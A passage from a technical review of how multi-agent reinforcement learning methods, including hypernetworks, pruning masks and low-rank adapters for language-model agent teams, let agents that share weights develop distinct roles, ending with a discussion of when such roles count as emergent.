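where the gradient is with respect to θᵢ. The advantage A measures how much better the joint action was than the team's average result from the same situation. But training cannot change θᵢ directly, because the hypernetwork generates it. The chain rule converts the desired change in θᵢ into a change in ψ by multiplying it by Gᵢ, the derivative of f(eᵢ; ψ) with respect to ψ. All agents use the same hypernetwork, so their contributions add up:

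∇R(ψ) = Σᵢ Gᵢ Zᵢ

Here R is the team's expected return. The agent part, Gᵢ, depends on the agent's vector but not on its observations, so it is the same for every sample in a batch. All the randomness of observations, actions and rewards is in Zᵢ. An ordinary shared network with IDs has no such split because the ID and the observation pass through the same layers.

Tessera and colleagues argue that HyperMARL reduces interference because it averages out the noise in each agent's Zᵢ before combining the agents. This does not follow from the formula alone, because the order of summation does not change the result and a large Gᵢ could amplify the noise that remains.

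The final layer of the hypernetwork shows more directly how the split can help. Let zᵢ be the output of the hidden layer for agent i, or the one-hot ID in the linear version. For the weights of the final layer, the inner product of two agents' gradients works out as

(1 + ⟨zᵢ, zⱼ⟩) ⟨Zᵢ, Zⱼ⟩

The 1 comes from the shared vector b. Agents whose vectors zᵢ and zⱼ are similar strongly affect each other's weights, for better or worse, while agents whose vectors are at right angles affect each other only through b. The hypernetwork can therefore learn how much one agent's experience should change another's policy.

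In the earlier example, two agents see the same observation o but need opposite actions. The cosine similarity of their gradients in a single-layer network with IDs was −0.94 when o contained sixteen previous actions. With a linear hypernetwork, it is −0.5 whatever the size of o, and zero if b is removed.

In the Specialisation Game, the MLP version scored higher than the shared network with IDs, and its agents' gradients conflicted less. This supports the conflict account more strongly than the earlier experiment did, because the agents kept their observations.

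### Teams that need different policies

Tessera and colleagues tested HyperMARL on 22 scenarios with 2 to 30 agents. In Dispersion, a test also used for DiCo, four agents do best when each eats a different piece of food. Separate networks learned the best policy for this test within 20 million steps. Full sharing with IDs did not, and its MAPPO version had still not learned it after 40 million steps.

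Both versions of HyperMARL matched the separate networks. This is unsurprising for the linear version, which gives each agent its own complete set of weights. The MLP result is more informative because one set of weights generates all four policies. A shared network with as many weights as HyperMARL also did worse, so the size of the hypernetwork does not explain the result.

HyperMARL's SND was about as high as that of separate networks, and its policy gradients had lower variance than those of a fully shared network with agent IDs. Tessera and colleagues predicted the lower variance, but success could partly explain it, since a team that has settled on a good plan gets steadier feedback.

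The hardest test was a Multi-Agent MuJoCo task in which 17 agents each controlled one joint of a simulated humanoid. HyperMARL clearly beat MAPPO with a shared policy, and it matched both MAPPO with separate policies and HAPPO, which updates separate policies one after another. It was the only method with a shared policy that learned stably. A joint's place in the body largely determines its job, so this result is evidence that one hypernetwork can hold many different policies, but it gives little evidence about whether the hypernetwork can develop a division of labour on its own.

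The blind-particle task, which Christianos and colleagues designed for SePS, allows a comparison with grouping agents in advance. The table gives average scores for 30 agents of five colours, where closer to zero is better:

| Colour groups | No sharing | Full sharing with agent ID | SePS | HyperMARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal groups | −403 | −835 | −422 | −418 |
| Groups of 2, 2, 2, 15 and 9 | −411 | −781 | −412 | −390 |

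The differences between the three better methods are within the margin of error. HyperMARL achieved its result without a stage that sorts agents into groups, although Tessera and colleagues tuned its learning rate and hidden layer for each scenario.

### Where ordinary sharing keeps up

Gradient conflict does not always stop a shared network from specialising. In Navigation, agents move to assigned goals, which may be the same for all agents, different for each, or shared by some. Every agent observes all the goals, so the shared network has to combine each agent's ID with its observation to pick the right one, which should be difficult according to the conflict account. With two or four agents, full sharing with IDs still remained competitive with separate networks and HyperMARL, even when every agent had its own goal. HyperMARL had a clear lead only with eight agents.

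Tessera and colleagues attribute this to Navigation's dense rewards, which depend at every step on whether an agent is getting closer to its goal. Frequent feedback may let a shared network learn despite the conflict, whereas in Dispersion an agent has to reach food before it learns anything. The number of agents probably matters too, since each additional agent with its own goal adds conflicting updates.

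On SMAX, a fast simulator of StarCraft-style battles, agents mostly do best by acting alike. HyperMARL reached about the same final win rates as full sharing with teams of up to 20 agents, though full sharing sometimes learned slightly faster on the simpler maps. HyperMARL therefore doesn't appear to make agents behave differently when differing doesn't help.

But this depends on the settings. In the battle with 20 agents, full sharing won 42% of the time at its best learning rate. At the same learning rate, HyperMARL won 45% with embeddings of 4 numbers and a hidden layer of 16 units, but only 12% with embeddings of 64 numbers and a hidden layer of 64 units. Tessera and colleagues suggest that small embeddings make it easier for agents to learn similar behaviour. If so, when designers choose the embedding size, they are still indirectly setting how much agents can differ.

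### Putting the observation back

In the most direct test of the split, Tessera and colleagues removed it by feeding the observation into the hypernetwork along with the agent's embedding, so that both again passed through the same layers. Performance fell in Dispersion and in the 17-joint humanoid.

The split clearly matters, but removing it may have made learning harder through gradient conflict, unstable policy weights or both, and the ablation cannot separate the two. When the observation is an input, the hypernetwork produces new policy weights at every step, and a small change in what the agent sees can alter the whole policy. ROMA may have had the same problem when its roles were redrawn at random and its added losses were switched off.

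HyperMARL normally scales the hypernetwork so that the first policies it generates have weights of the usual size. When another ablation removed this scaling, the humanoid team did much worse, but results on Dispersion hardly changed.

The learned embeddings give some indication of how the hypernetwork adapts to different tasks. Tessera and colleagues trained four agents in Navigation and measured the cosine distance between each pair of embeddings, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. Every pair started at a distance of 1. The mean distance fell to 0.882 when the agents shared one goal and was 1.010 when they had different goals.

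The first change is statistically significant but small, equivalent to reducing the angle between the vectors from 90 degrees to about 83. The second figure is almost exactly the starting value, so training did not move the embeddings further apart. Embeddings are also an imperfect guide to behaviour, because a hypernetwork can turn two different embeddings into policies that act alike.

### Removing different parts for different agents

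A network can also hold several policies if each agent uses a different part of it. *Parameter Sharing with Network Pruning for Scalable Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Sung, 2023) does this with random masks. Its method, SNP-PS, switches off a fixed fraction of the neurons in each layer, chosen separately for each agent. Only the agents that keep a neuron train it, so some neurons learn from several agents and others from just one. The masks are set at random before training and never change, so which neurons the agents share is a matter of chance.

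SNP-PS outperformed SePS and full parameter sharing, with or without agent IDs, on four StarCraft maps. The largest gain was on 5m_vs_6m, where each of the five identical Marines used a network with a random 10% of the neurons removed from both hidden layers. The gain disappeared when all the agents used the same pruned network, so it came from the differences between the agents' pruning masks rather than from pruning itself.

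The designer has to choose how much to prune, and the right amount depends on team size. With 10% of neurons pruned for each agent, all five Marines share about 59% of the neurons in a layer (0.9⁵). A team of 27 would share only 6%. The best ratio also varied by task and by network. In a foraging task, the value networks learned best with 90% of the last hidden layer removed, while the policy networks learned best with 10% removed.

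Li, Pan and Zhang (2024), in *Kaleidoscope*, let training decide what to remove. All agents share one set of weights, and each agent has a learned threshold for every weight. Agent i uses weight θₖ only if |θₖ| is above the agent's threshold for it. If Mᵢ is the resulting mask, with ones for the weights in use and zeros elsewhere, Kaleidoscope also maximises a diversity term:

Σᵢ≠ⱼ ‖θ ⊙ (Mᵢ − Mⱼ)‖₁

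The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. The term adds up the sizes of all the weights that one agent in a pair uses and the other does not. Because the masks tend to remove more and more of the network, Kaleidoscope occasionally resets weights that no agent is using.

In a pursuit game, four predators with full parameter sharing all chased the same prey, while predators trained with Kaleidoscope split into two groups. Of the parts of Kaleidoscope that Li and colleagues removed in tests, the diversity term mattered most. Without it, the masks made each agent's network smaller but didn't make the agents different enough, and performance fell.

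Kaleidoscope's masks worked better on individual weights than on whole neurons. Kim and Sung found the opposite for random masks, where removing individual weights did worse than full sharing. Masking individual weights therefore seems to help only if the masks are learned.

This diversity term rewards agents for having different weights, whereas the bonus in CDS rewards different actions. Two agents could therefore satisfy it with networks that behave identically. The term also changes what the team optimises, so Bettini and colleagues' objection to diversity bonuses applies to it too.

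Agents do not always need a diversity term to specialise. Tessera and colleagues compared HyperMARL, which had no such term, with Kaleidoscope on four MuJoCo tasks, using the training algorithm for which Kaleidoscope had tuned settings. Kaleidoscope scored higher on one task, with a four-legged robot (6,161 to 5,887), and HyperMARL scored slightly higher on the other three. The confidence intervals overlapped on all four tasks. HyperMARL also used fewer value networks (two, compared with Kaleidoscope's five).

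### Cloning neurons where gradients cancel

Masks separate agents throughout the network, even where their gradients don't conflict. GradPS, from Qin and colleagues, makes several copies of each futile neuron and assigns each copy to a group of agents whose gradients conflict little. The agents still share all the other neurons.

Of these designs, GradPS follows most directly from the conflict account because it adds separate weights only where it detects a conflict. Qin and colleagues report that it learned diverse policies and performed well. However, the designer has to set the number of groups and the threshold for excessive conflict.

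*HPS* attributes the conflict to the length of a neuron's weight vector, so it varies only the length between agents and keeps the direction common to all of them. A small generator produces the factors that scale the neurons up or down for each agent. *HPS* significantly outperformed earlier methods on both StarCraft benchmarks and two other sets of tasks.

### Low-rank adapters

An adapter adds a small number of weights to a network that stays fixed. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the usual method for adjusting large language models in this way. Zhang, Kapoor and Sun (2025), in *Low-Rank Agent-Specific Adaptation (LoRASA) for Multi-Agent Policy Learning*, apply it to teams by treating each agent as a separate task. If W is a shared weight matrix with d rows and k columns, agent i uses

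Wᵢ = W + AᵢBᵢ

where Aᵢ has d rows and r columns, and Bᵢ has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank. Each adapter has r(d + k) weights, compared with dk for a separate matrix. At rank 8, an adapter for a 64 × 64 layer has 1,024 weights, a quarter of the 4,096 in the layer itself. For a 4,096 × 4,096 layer, of the size found in language models, it would have only 0.4% as many. The saving is therefore modest in the small networks typical of multi-agent reinforcement learning.

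Training has two phases. The agents first learn one shared policy in the usual way, with agent IDs among the inputs. LoRASA then freezes that policy and trains each agent's adapter on that agent's own experience. Gradients from different agents cannot conflict in the second phase because the agents share no trainable weights. But they also stop learning from one another's experience, so the shared policy must already contain most of the skills they have in common.

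The timing of the switch therefore matters. Zhang and colleagues trained for up to 12 million steps and found that switching to adapters worked best while the shared policy was still improving steadily. On the StarCraft map MMM2, the best time to switch was after 2 million steps with one training algorithm and after about 7 million with MAPPO. With MAPPO, switching earlier brought no gain over plain sharing.

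LoRASA often beat full sharing with IDs and matched or beat separate networks in MuJoCo and StarCraft. However, plain sharing remained better on the StarCraft map 3s5z_vs_3s6z, and LoRASA did not help in a two-agent humanoid task, where MAPPO learned almost nothing and the adapters had no useful policy to build on.

A rank of 8 usually matched or beat higher ranks, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that the differences between agents occupy a small part of the space of possible policies. Another possible reason is that each adapter learns from only one agent's data, and larger adapters need more data. Adapting every layer worked better than adapting only the output layer, so the agents apparently benefited from processing their observations differently as well as from choosing different actions.

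Zhang and colleagues left out SMACv2 because its random choice of units could give some adapters more training than others. On that benchmark, Kaleidoscope uses one mask per unit type instead of one per agent, so the designer decides in advance that units of the same type belong together.

### Masks on singular values

Kim, Oh and Kim (2026), in *Prism*, reduce the agent-specific part further. Any matrix can be written as a singular value decomposition,

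W = U diag(s) Vᵀ

where the columns of U and V are directions and the numbers in s, called singular values, set how strongly each pair of directions counts. A pair works like a channel that detects one pattern in the layer's input and turns it into one pattern in its output. All agents share U, V and s, and each agent has a learned mask that weakens some of the channels or switches them off. The designer reserves a fixed share of the channels, about half, for all agents to use unmasked.

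Like HPS, Prism gives all agents the same directions but each agent its own strengths. It also has a diversity term, which HPS lacks. This term is similar to Kaleidoscope's and rewards agents for using different channels. Another term keeps the directions nearly perpendicular to each other, so that changing one channel does not alter another.

Prism matched or beat the other sharing methods on most tasks in foraging, SMACv2 and MuJoCo. Removing the diversity term substantially reduced its performance with a four-legged robot. Kim and colleagues gave this term a weight of 5 in foraging and SMACv2 and 0.1 in MuJoCo. They acknowledge that some of Prism's settings need tuning for each task.

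### Teams with several good solutions

All these methods let agents behave differently, but a task may also have several equally good team plans. *Towards Complete Multi-Agent Coordination Policy Learning via Denoising Maximum Entropy Optimization* (2026) argues that clustering and masks struggle with such tasks, and introduces a shared-policy algorithm called Dspic. It learns an embedding of each agent's role and uses it to project the agent's input into a different region of the input space, so that different agents' inputs barely overlap even when they observe the same thing. Terry and colleagues used the same idea in their proof when they tagged observations with agent numbers, but Dspic separates the whole input rather than just appending a label.

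Dspic also replaces the usual policy with a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and refines it in steps until it becomes an action. It can represent several distinct good actions, where a Gaussian policy would average them. The paper reports that Dspic learns faster than earlier methods in MuJoCo, foraging, SMAC and SMACv2.

Giving each agent a more flexible policy does not by itself determine which plan the team will follow. In the XOR game, two agents that independently choose between the two actions at random still fail half the time. Dspic's role embeddings could solve this by giving the agents different preferences, but the team would then settle on one plan, as agents with separate networks do.

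### Costs and settings

The methods need very different numbers of weights. The table gives the number for one 64 × 64 layer in a team of ten, excluding the layer's own biases. For comparison, the layer has 4,096 weights with full sharing and 40,960 with no sharing.

| Method | What each agent has of its own | Weights for ten agents | What the designer sets | Diversity term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
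| SNP-PS | A fixed random mask on neurons | 4,096 | Share of neurons removed in each layer | No |
| GradPS | Copies of some neurons, shared within a group | 4,096 plus the copies | Number of groups, conflict threshold | No |
| Prism | A mask on singular values | 8,896 | Share of common channels, weights of two added terms | Yes |
| LoRASA, rank 8 | An adapter | 14,336 | Rank, time of the switch | No |
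| Kaleidoscope | A threshold for every weight | 45,056 | Weight of the diversity term, timing and rate of resets | Yes |
| HyperMARL, linear | A full set of corrections | 45,056 | No special settings | No |
| HyperMARL, MLP | An embedding | About 266,000 | Size of the embedding and hidden layer | No |

The MLP version of HyperMARL is by far the largest because its final layer needs 65 weights for every weight it generates, one for each of the 64 hidden units and one for the bias. It hardly grows with the team, since a new agent adds only an embedding, so separate networks become larger in total at about 65 agents. The embeddings stop changing after training, so each agent can keep its generated policy and discard the hypernetwork.

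Masks can take a lot of storage in large teams. When Kim and colleagues compared storage for 1,024 agents, the agent-specific part made up 99.9% of the total for Kaleidoscope, 32% for SNP-PS and 15% for Prism. Kaleidoscope does save computation when the agents act, because they can skip their masked weights. In MuJoCo, it needed 68% as many operations as full sharing with IDs.

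## Cleaners and eaters: language-model agents with shared and private adapters

Adapters save the most in language models, which have billions of weights. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (Mao and Perrault, 2026) used adapters to train teams of small language models to play games on a grid. In one game, Cleanup, seven agents with identical abilities split into cleaners and eaters. They all received the same team reward and had no role labels or diversity bonus.

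The seven agents share a river and an orchard. Dirt collects in the river, and apples grow only while the dirt stays below a threshold. The team's score for a 150-step episode is the number of apples it eats. Cleaning earns nothing directly, but if nobody cleans, no apples grow. The rules don't require permanent roles, since the agents could take turns cleaning and eating.

### A menu of short actions

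In the main comparisons, each agent runs on Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion weights. The model receives a text description of the agent's surroundings and replies with a letter. At first, each letter stood for a single move, such as stepping, turning or firing a beam that removes dirt. The untrained model chose the beam in 95.8% of 5,250 decisions and never turned to face the dirt, so the team scored nothing. Reinforcement learning raised the beam's share to 98.4%. It could not correct the behaviour because none of the actions the model tried led to a reward.

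Mao and Perrault therefore replaced the single moves with a menu of *options*, short behaviours such as "eat apple at (2, 11)", "clean dirt at (4, 5)" or "go to the river". Once an agent picks an option, ordinary code finds the shortest path and carries out the moves. A Cleanup agent then makes a decision on only about 40% of the steps. Building the menu takes three steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.8, a much larger language model, reads the game's source code and drafts a list of options. Each option comes with a test of whether it achieved what its name promises.
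2. Agents pick options at random, and a program records which attempts succeed.
3. A fixed algorithm hides an option in a given situation if it has failed there at least five times and never succeeded.

The menu lists cleaning and eating as separate, ready-made options, so an agent can specialise simply by preferring one kind, although the menu does not determine which agents clean.

### Scoring whole episodes

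The training method is a multi-agent version of group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which judges each attempt by comparing it with other attempts at the same task. One round works like this:

1. The team plays K episodes with its current policies. In Cleanup, K is 4.
2. Each episode k receives a score Rₖ, the number of apples the whole team ate.
3. The algorithm compares this score with the group's mean μ and standard deviation σ to get the advantage Aₖ = (Rₖ − μ) / σ.
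4. If Aₖ is positive, every choice that any agent made in episode k becomes more likely. If it is negative, those choices become less likely. The method limits the size of each update, and a KL penalty keeps the policy close to a reference policy.

Suppose the team eats 40, 60, 60 and 80 apples in four episodes. The advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. In the best episode, an agent that only cleaned gets the same credit as one that ate 30 apples, so cleaning can spread even though it earns no reward directly. An agent that stood still gets the same credit too. Only a comparison over many episodes can separate useful work from idling alongside good teammates.

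### One adapter or seven

The important difference is which weights the last step adjusts. The base model stays frozen in both cases. With a shared adapter, all seven agents' choices update one set of extra weights. With private adapters, each agent has its own set, and only its own choices update it.

Mao and Perrault compared the two arrangements in three games. In Overcooked, two cooks make onion soup and deliver it. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples from six patches, and a patch never recovers once they have stripped it bare. The table gives averages and standard deviations over 20 evaluation episodes:

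| Actions | Adapters | Cleanup (apples) | Overcooked (deliveries) | Commons Harvest (apples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu | Private | 93.25 ± 16.84 | 6.80 ± 1.89 | 95.68 ± 15.63 |
| Menu | Shared | 0.10 ± 0.45 | 2.25 ± 1.59 | 90.44 ± 18.19 |
| Menu | None (untrained) | 0 | 0.20 ± 0.51 | 76.63 ± 18.24 |
| Free-form | Private | 59.70 ± 47.66 | 0 | 91.74 ± 16.49 |
| Single moves | Private | 0 | 0 | 0 |

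The shared adapter failed almost completely in Cleanup. Its mean and standard deviation correspond to two apples in one episode and none in the other nineteen. During training, its score occasionally jumped to about 55 apples and then fell back. In Commons Harvest, where the agents can all do the same thing, the difference between shared and private adapters was much smaller than the variation between episodes.

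Mao and Perrault suggest that the failure occurs because the agents remain copies of one policy and their conflicting updates average out in the shared weights. This is the same gradient-conflict explanation given for the specialisation game, but they did not measure the gradients.

Even with a shared adapter, the agents probably differed, because each prompt includes the agent's number. A Cleanup prompt opens with "You are agent 0" and an Overcooked prompt with "You are player 1". Mao and Perrault do not say whether the shared adapter received these labels too, but it apparently did, since the compared versions of a game differ only in the part under test. If so, this was full sharing with agent ID, and the adapter could in principle have learned to clean as agent 0 and eat as agent 1, although it did not.

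A name in a prompt, such as "agent 0", may also be a weaker ID than a one-hot vector. It makes up very little of the text, and before training, changing "agent 0" to "agent 3" should have little effect on a language model's behaviour. Private adapters can differentiate the agents even if the name has no effect. They normally start with no effect on the model's output, so the agents behave almost identically at first. Chance differences in the actions each agent tries then accumulate in its own adapter weights.

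### Three eaters, three cleaners and one idler

With private adapters, three agents ate about 57 to 60 apples each and three ate none. The eaters stayed in the orchard, the cleaners stayed along the riverbank, and the seventh agent hardly moved. With the shared adapter, the agents ate nearly equal numbers of apples.

The agents began with the same abilities, so differences in unit type can't explain this division of labour, whereas they can explain the Medivac's role in StarCraft. The division lasts, at least within an episode. The idle agent shows that a team reward doesn't ensure that every agent works.

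However, the individual counts do not match the team's average. Three eaters with at least 57 apples each have at least 171 in total, far above the mean of 93.25, so the counts must come from other episodes or another run. Mao and Perrault don't explain the difference. They also checked who took which role for only one training seed.

Private adapters alone did not split the agents into cleaners and eaters. In the free-form version, agents wrote out an action and its target instead of choosing from a menu, and the code carried out the action if it was valid. All seven agents then ate apples, and the one that ate most changed from episode to episode. Mao and Perrault suggest that the menu made it easier for each adapter to settle on one kind of option.

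The free-form team still ate almost 60 apples on average. A team without lasting roles can therefore do fairly well in Cleanup, and a lack of roles does not fully explain why the shared adapter scored close to zero. Several features of the comparison may have contributed:

- Each arrangement had only one training seed. The shared adapter's brief jumps to 55 apples suggest that another run could have ended quite differently.
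- The seven private adapters together had seven times as many trainable weights. Mao and Perrault argue from the Commons Harvest result that capacity was not the problem, but they did not test a larger shared adapter.
- They chose the training settings in small pilot runs and did not tune them separately for the shared adapter, which learns from seven agents' choices at once.

The success of private adapters is better supported. They averaged between 60 and 106 apples in Cleanup across four language models, with five seeds each. Results varied between seeds, with standard deviations of up to 51.

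### When one cook can do everything

The Overcooked results show why a high team score is poor evidence of a division of labour. In the Asymmetric Advantages layout, which the table above uses, the cooks work in separate halves of the kitchen, and each half has everything needed to make soup. After training with private adapters, one cook chose to load onions about 69% of the time and also handled the later stages. The other chose to wait 72% of the time, and the two never passed anything to each other.

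Mao and Perrault then placed each trained cook alone in the kitchen. One delivered 4 soups and the other delivered 2, so both had learned the whole job and the team did not depend on cooperation. The pair's average of 6.80 is higher than either solo score, which suggests the second cook helped somewhat when it wasn't waiting.

In a second layout, Forced Coordination, one side has the ingredients and the other has the pots and the serving window. The trained pair delivered 7.57 soups on average, and neither cook delivered any alone. The agents needed each other, but their roles were already fixed by the kitchen's layout.

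In the first layout, either cook can make soup without help, so two cooks with the same policy could both have worked productively. Yet cooks with the shared adapter delivered only a third as many soups as those with private adapters. The difficulty of holding two roles in one adapter may therefore not fully explain the low score.

In Commons Harvest, training changed the agents' behaviour in a way that was not visible in the score. In a separate evaluation, training with private adapters raised the number of apples from about 77 to 98. The untrained team had destroyed all six patches by about step 200, whereas the trained team still had about 2.5 patches at step 400. Roughly two agents picked apples while the others waited. This waiting kept the patches alive, although waiting had been harmful or useless in the first kitchen.

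### Positions without job descriptions

A team of language models can also divide its work by the order in which the agents act. In *NeuroMAS*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) arranged agents in layers, like the units of a neural network. Agents in the first layer read a question and write messages to agents in the second, which write to a final agent that gives the answer. Each agent has a private adapter, and all of them learn from whether the final answer is correct. The designer fixes the agents' positions but does not assign jobs such as "critic" or "planner".

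To see whether the adapters had specialised, Lu and colleagues tested them outside their usual positions. They took adapters from a five-agent team and gave each of them the inputs that belong to different positions. They then measured how far the adapter changed the base model's predictions, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and never exceeds 1:

| Adapter | First-layer input | Second-layer input | Final agent's input |
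|---|---|---|---|
| From the first layer | 0.0374 | 0.0009 | 0.0002 |
| From the second layer | 0.0003 | 0.0045 | 0.0007 |

Each adapter had its largest effect on the kind of prompt it was trained on. This is some evidence of specialisation, but adapters that had learned similar skills would probably show the same pattern, because each was trained on only one kind of prompt. The divergences also measure only how much an adapter changes the output, not whether the change is useful.

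Some transcripts show later agents correcting earlier ones. For example, when asked for the total mass of a solution of 25 grams of salt in 1,000 grams of water, both first-layer agents answered 975 grams, but both second-layer agents gave the right answer, 1,025 grams.

Another experiment by Lu and colleagues is a closer test of whether agents can exchange roles. They enlarged a trained three-agent team to five agents and continued training on Navigate, a set of questions about following directions. The new team reached 48% accuracy with the old adapters in their original layers, 46% with the first-layer and second-layer adapters swapped, and 47.5% with both placed in the second layer. A team trained from scratch reached 41%.

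Most of the benefit therefore came from having trained adapters, and their original positions mattered little. But the adapters could adjust to their new positions during the additional training, so a stricter test would swap them and measure accuracy before any further training.

The agents did not need a written ID either. Lu and colleagues retrained the teams on science questions without the line that told each agent its position, and average accuracy did not fall. The agents could still become different because they had private adapters and received different messages.

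### Teams with assigned roles

Most language-model teams receive their roles in writing. Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, trained a searcher to find documents and a generator to answer questions with them. Unlike the Cleanup agents, these two have different rewards. The searcher earns a reward if the documents are sufficient and the generator attempts an answer. The generator earns one for a correct answer, or for declining to answer when the documents are insufficient.

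Park and colleagues compared one adapter for both roles with a dedicated adapter for each. In their main experiments, they instead trained all the weights of a single model that both roles shared. The table gives the average percentage of exactly correct answers on seven sets of questions:

| Base model | One shared adapter | Two dedicated adapters | One shared model, all weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
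| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.5 | 39.8 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.2 | 46.6 | 47.2 |

Dedicated adapters scored 1.3 and 1.4 points higher, a much smaller gap than in Cleanup. But they did worse than the fully trained shared model, so two roles can share all their weights and still perform well.

On Qwen3-8B, the shared adapter was slightly ahead early in training, but the dedicated adapters later overtook it. Park and colleagues suggest that the roles first benefit from sharing and then begin to interfere with each other. The total size of the adapters was the same in both arrangements, but the learning rates differed. The dedicated searcher's learning rate was about a fifth of the shared adapter's, which could explain some of its slow start.

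Other studies do not find the same early lead for sharing. *UnityMAS-O* (2026) describes a search team with five roles and compares one shared model of three billion weights with four separate models of that size. The separate models learned slightly faster and scored 0.529 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the shared model scored 0.522 with a quarter of the total weights.

Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, also found that separate adapters learned faster and usually reached a higher peak. They trained teams on mathematics and programming problems in 36 configurations, once each. In one type of team, a generator writes a solution and an evaluator decides whether the generator should try again.

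Zeng and colleagues traced the shared adapter's slow learning to how the algorithm averages the loss. It averages over the words of each output, so a short verdict counts as much as a solution thousands of words long. This gave the evaluator well over an equal share of the gradient and the generator a smaller one. When they reweighted the roles, the shared adapter learned as fast as separate ones and reached the same peak. An apparent conflict between roles can therefore be an imbalance in how much each contributes to the update.

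When each role had a separate adapter, three agents working in parallel in the same role updated their shared adapter three times for every update to a single agent's adapter. The shared adapter could drift after its performance peaked, and accuracy then fell. Merging the three updates into one delayed the decline.

Training agents for their roles did not always beat training a single model to solve problems alone. When Zeng and colleagues put such a model in every role, it matched or beat the role-trained teams for two of the three team types. Only the generator and evaluator, trained with separate adapters, beat it. The evaluator learned to send back unfinished solutions, and the generator learned to complete them on the next attempt. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude in *Stronger-MAS* that the choice between shared and separate policies depends on the task.

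### Roles in the prompt or in the weights

The wording of the prompts probably explains much of the contrast with Cleanup. Even before training, a language model told to judge a solution behaves differently from one told to write a solution, so the shared adapter only has to improve behaviour that is already different. A prompt such as "You are agent 3" doesn't create this initial difference.

Liu and colleagues compared two versions of ExRole, which derives role instructions from earlier team play. In one, the three agents share an adapter in the ordinary way. In the other, a small network uses the agent's role to strengthen or weaken different parts of the shared adapter, so each role partly has its own weights. The role-dependent version scored 1.5 percentage points lower on MuSiQue and one point higher on 2WikiMultiHopQA, differences of three and two questions out of the 200 in each set.

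Role-specific weights therefore made no clear difference once the roles were in the prompt. In both versions, choices differed about 50 times as much between agents with different roles as between agents with the same role.

A shared policy can also decide which roles a team needs. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a language model that hires copies of itself for different jobs and learns from a collective reward. Over training in 15 software-engineering environments, the share of copies hired as builders fell by 25.8 percentage points, while the share hired as leads rose by 11.5 points and the share hired to check the work rose by 13.5. The changes were smaller on software benchmarks outside the training set, where the share of builders fell by 7.7 points and the shares of leads and checkers rose by 4.8 and 5.1.

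These copies have the same weights, so shared weights do not rule out a division of labour. The model divides the work by choosing a job for each copy, whereas the Cleanup agents could not assign jobs to one another. The hiring figures are only indirect evidence of specialisation because they are counts of the jobs the model fills and do not measure how differently the copies do them.

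## Whether roles produced by design count as emergent

A designer can influence a division of labour at four points: whether agents have to differ, how many roles there are, what each role involves, and which agent takes it. The main cases leave different parts of this to training:

| Case | Must agents differ? | How many roles? | What does each role involve? | Who takes it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
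| SePS | No, but each group has its own network | The designer or a clustering score sets the number | Training decides, but the task already treats the groups differently | Clustering decides before training |
| ROMA | No, but an added loss organises the roles | No fixed number | Training decides | A shared encoder decides at every step |
| RODE | No, agents may all choose the same role | The designer sets the number | Clustering sets the allowed actions, and training decides how to use them | A learned selector decides every few steps |
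| CDS | A bonus pays them to differ | No fixed number | Training decides | Training decides, through each agent's own layers |
| DiCo | Yes, by a set average amount | No fixed number, but the target can imply one | Training decides | Training decides, through each agent's own network |
| HyperMARL | No | No fixed number | Training decides | Training decides, through each agent's ID |
| Private adapters (Cleanup) | No | No fixed number | Training decides, using a menu that lists cleaning and eating separately | Training decides, starting from chance differences |

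The designer did not assign a particular job to a particular agent in any of these cases. The methods differ most clearly in whether they require agents to differ. CDS rewards agents for differing and DiCo forces them to, while HyperMARL and private adapters only make it possible.

In DiCo's rowing task, the diversity target also fixed an even split between two roles. Only six of the 2⁴ = 16 ways for four rowers to push forwards or backwards at full strength meet that target, and training has to find the two that turn the boat.

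A model can also design the roles. In *Avalon-M1*, a lead agent writes the specialists' role descriptions, chooses their tools, and can hire or fire them at any time. The roles are explicitly assigned, but no human specified them.

### Three meanings of "emergent"

Wang and colleagues call ROMA's roles emergent because training, not the designer, determines what each role involves. Most of the cases in the table meet this standard. RODE is a less clear case because its clustering step fixes what each role may do before the agents learn their tactics.

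Davtyan, Acuaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Specialization in Populations of Self-Supervised Collaborative Vision Experts*, argue that a division of labour is emergent only if all agents have the same objective, because giving them different losses or rewards would create roles by design. By that standard, the roles in the SePS warehouse would not be emergent, since red and blue robots earn rewards for different shelves.

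The philosopher Mark Bedau uses a broader notion, calling a large-scale pattern *weakly emergent* if it follows from small-scale rules but nobody can derive it without simulating them. Almost anything a neural network learns would meet this condition, including the behaviour of agents with hand-assigned jobs, so it does not help distinguish the cases.

On a stricter view, a division of work is emergent only if the task reward alone produces it. CDS, DiCo and ROMA do not meet this requirement. Without its added losses, ROMA did worse than an ordinary shared network on two of three maps. The requirement is strict because a diversity bonus can produce differences that do not help the team. If agents divide their work when they are rewarded only for the result, the division probably helps.

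One difficulty with this position is that the line between a bonus and a task reward can be arbitrary. The XOR game rewards two agents only when their actions differ, so its task reward is already a reward for being different. If a designer moved the CDS bonus into the rules of a game, the roles produced by the same training run would count as emergent instead of designed.

The other objection to the strict position is that a reward never produces roles by itself. The Cleanup agents also needed private adapters and a menu of ready-made behaviours. A defender of the position can reply that only incentives count, because an adapter lets agents differ but doesn't reward them for it, as a bonus does. On this view, the roles in Cleanup and HyperMARL are still emergent.

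On a third view, emergence is a matter of degree, because identical agents always need something to break the symmetry between them. Roles are more emergent the less of the final division the designer supplied. A designer who tells three of seven agents to clean has supplied nearly all of it, while one who gives the agents different random weights has supplied almost none.

### Ants that normally live alone

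Research on insects supports the idea that small differences can be enough to produce division of labour. Fewell and Page (1999), in *The emergence of division of labour in forced associations*, tested whether division of labour appears as soon as animals live in a group, without having to evolve separately. When two ant queens that normally live alone had to share a nest, they spent most of their time on different tasks.

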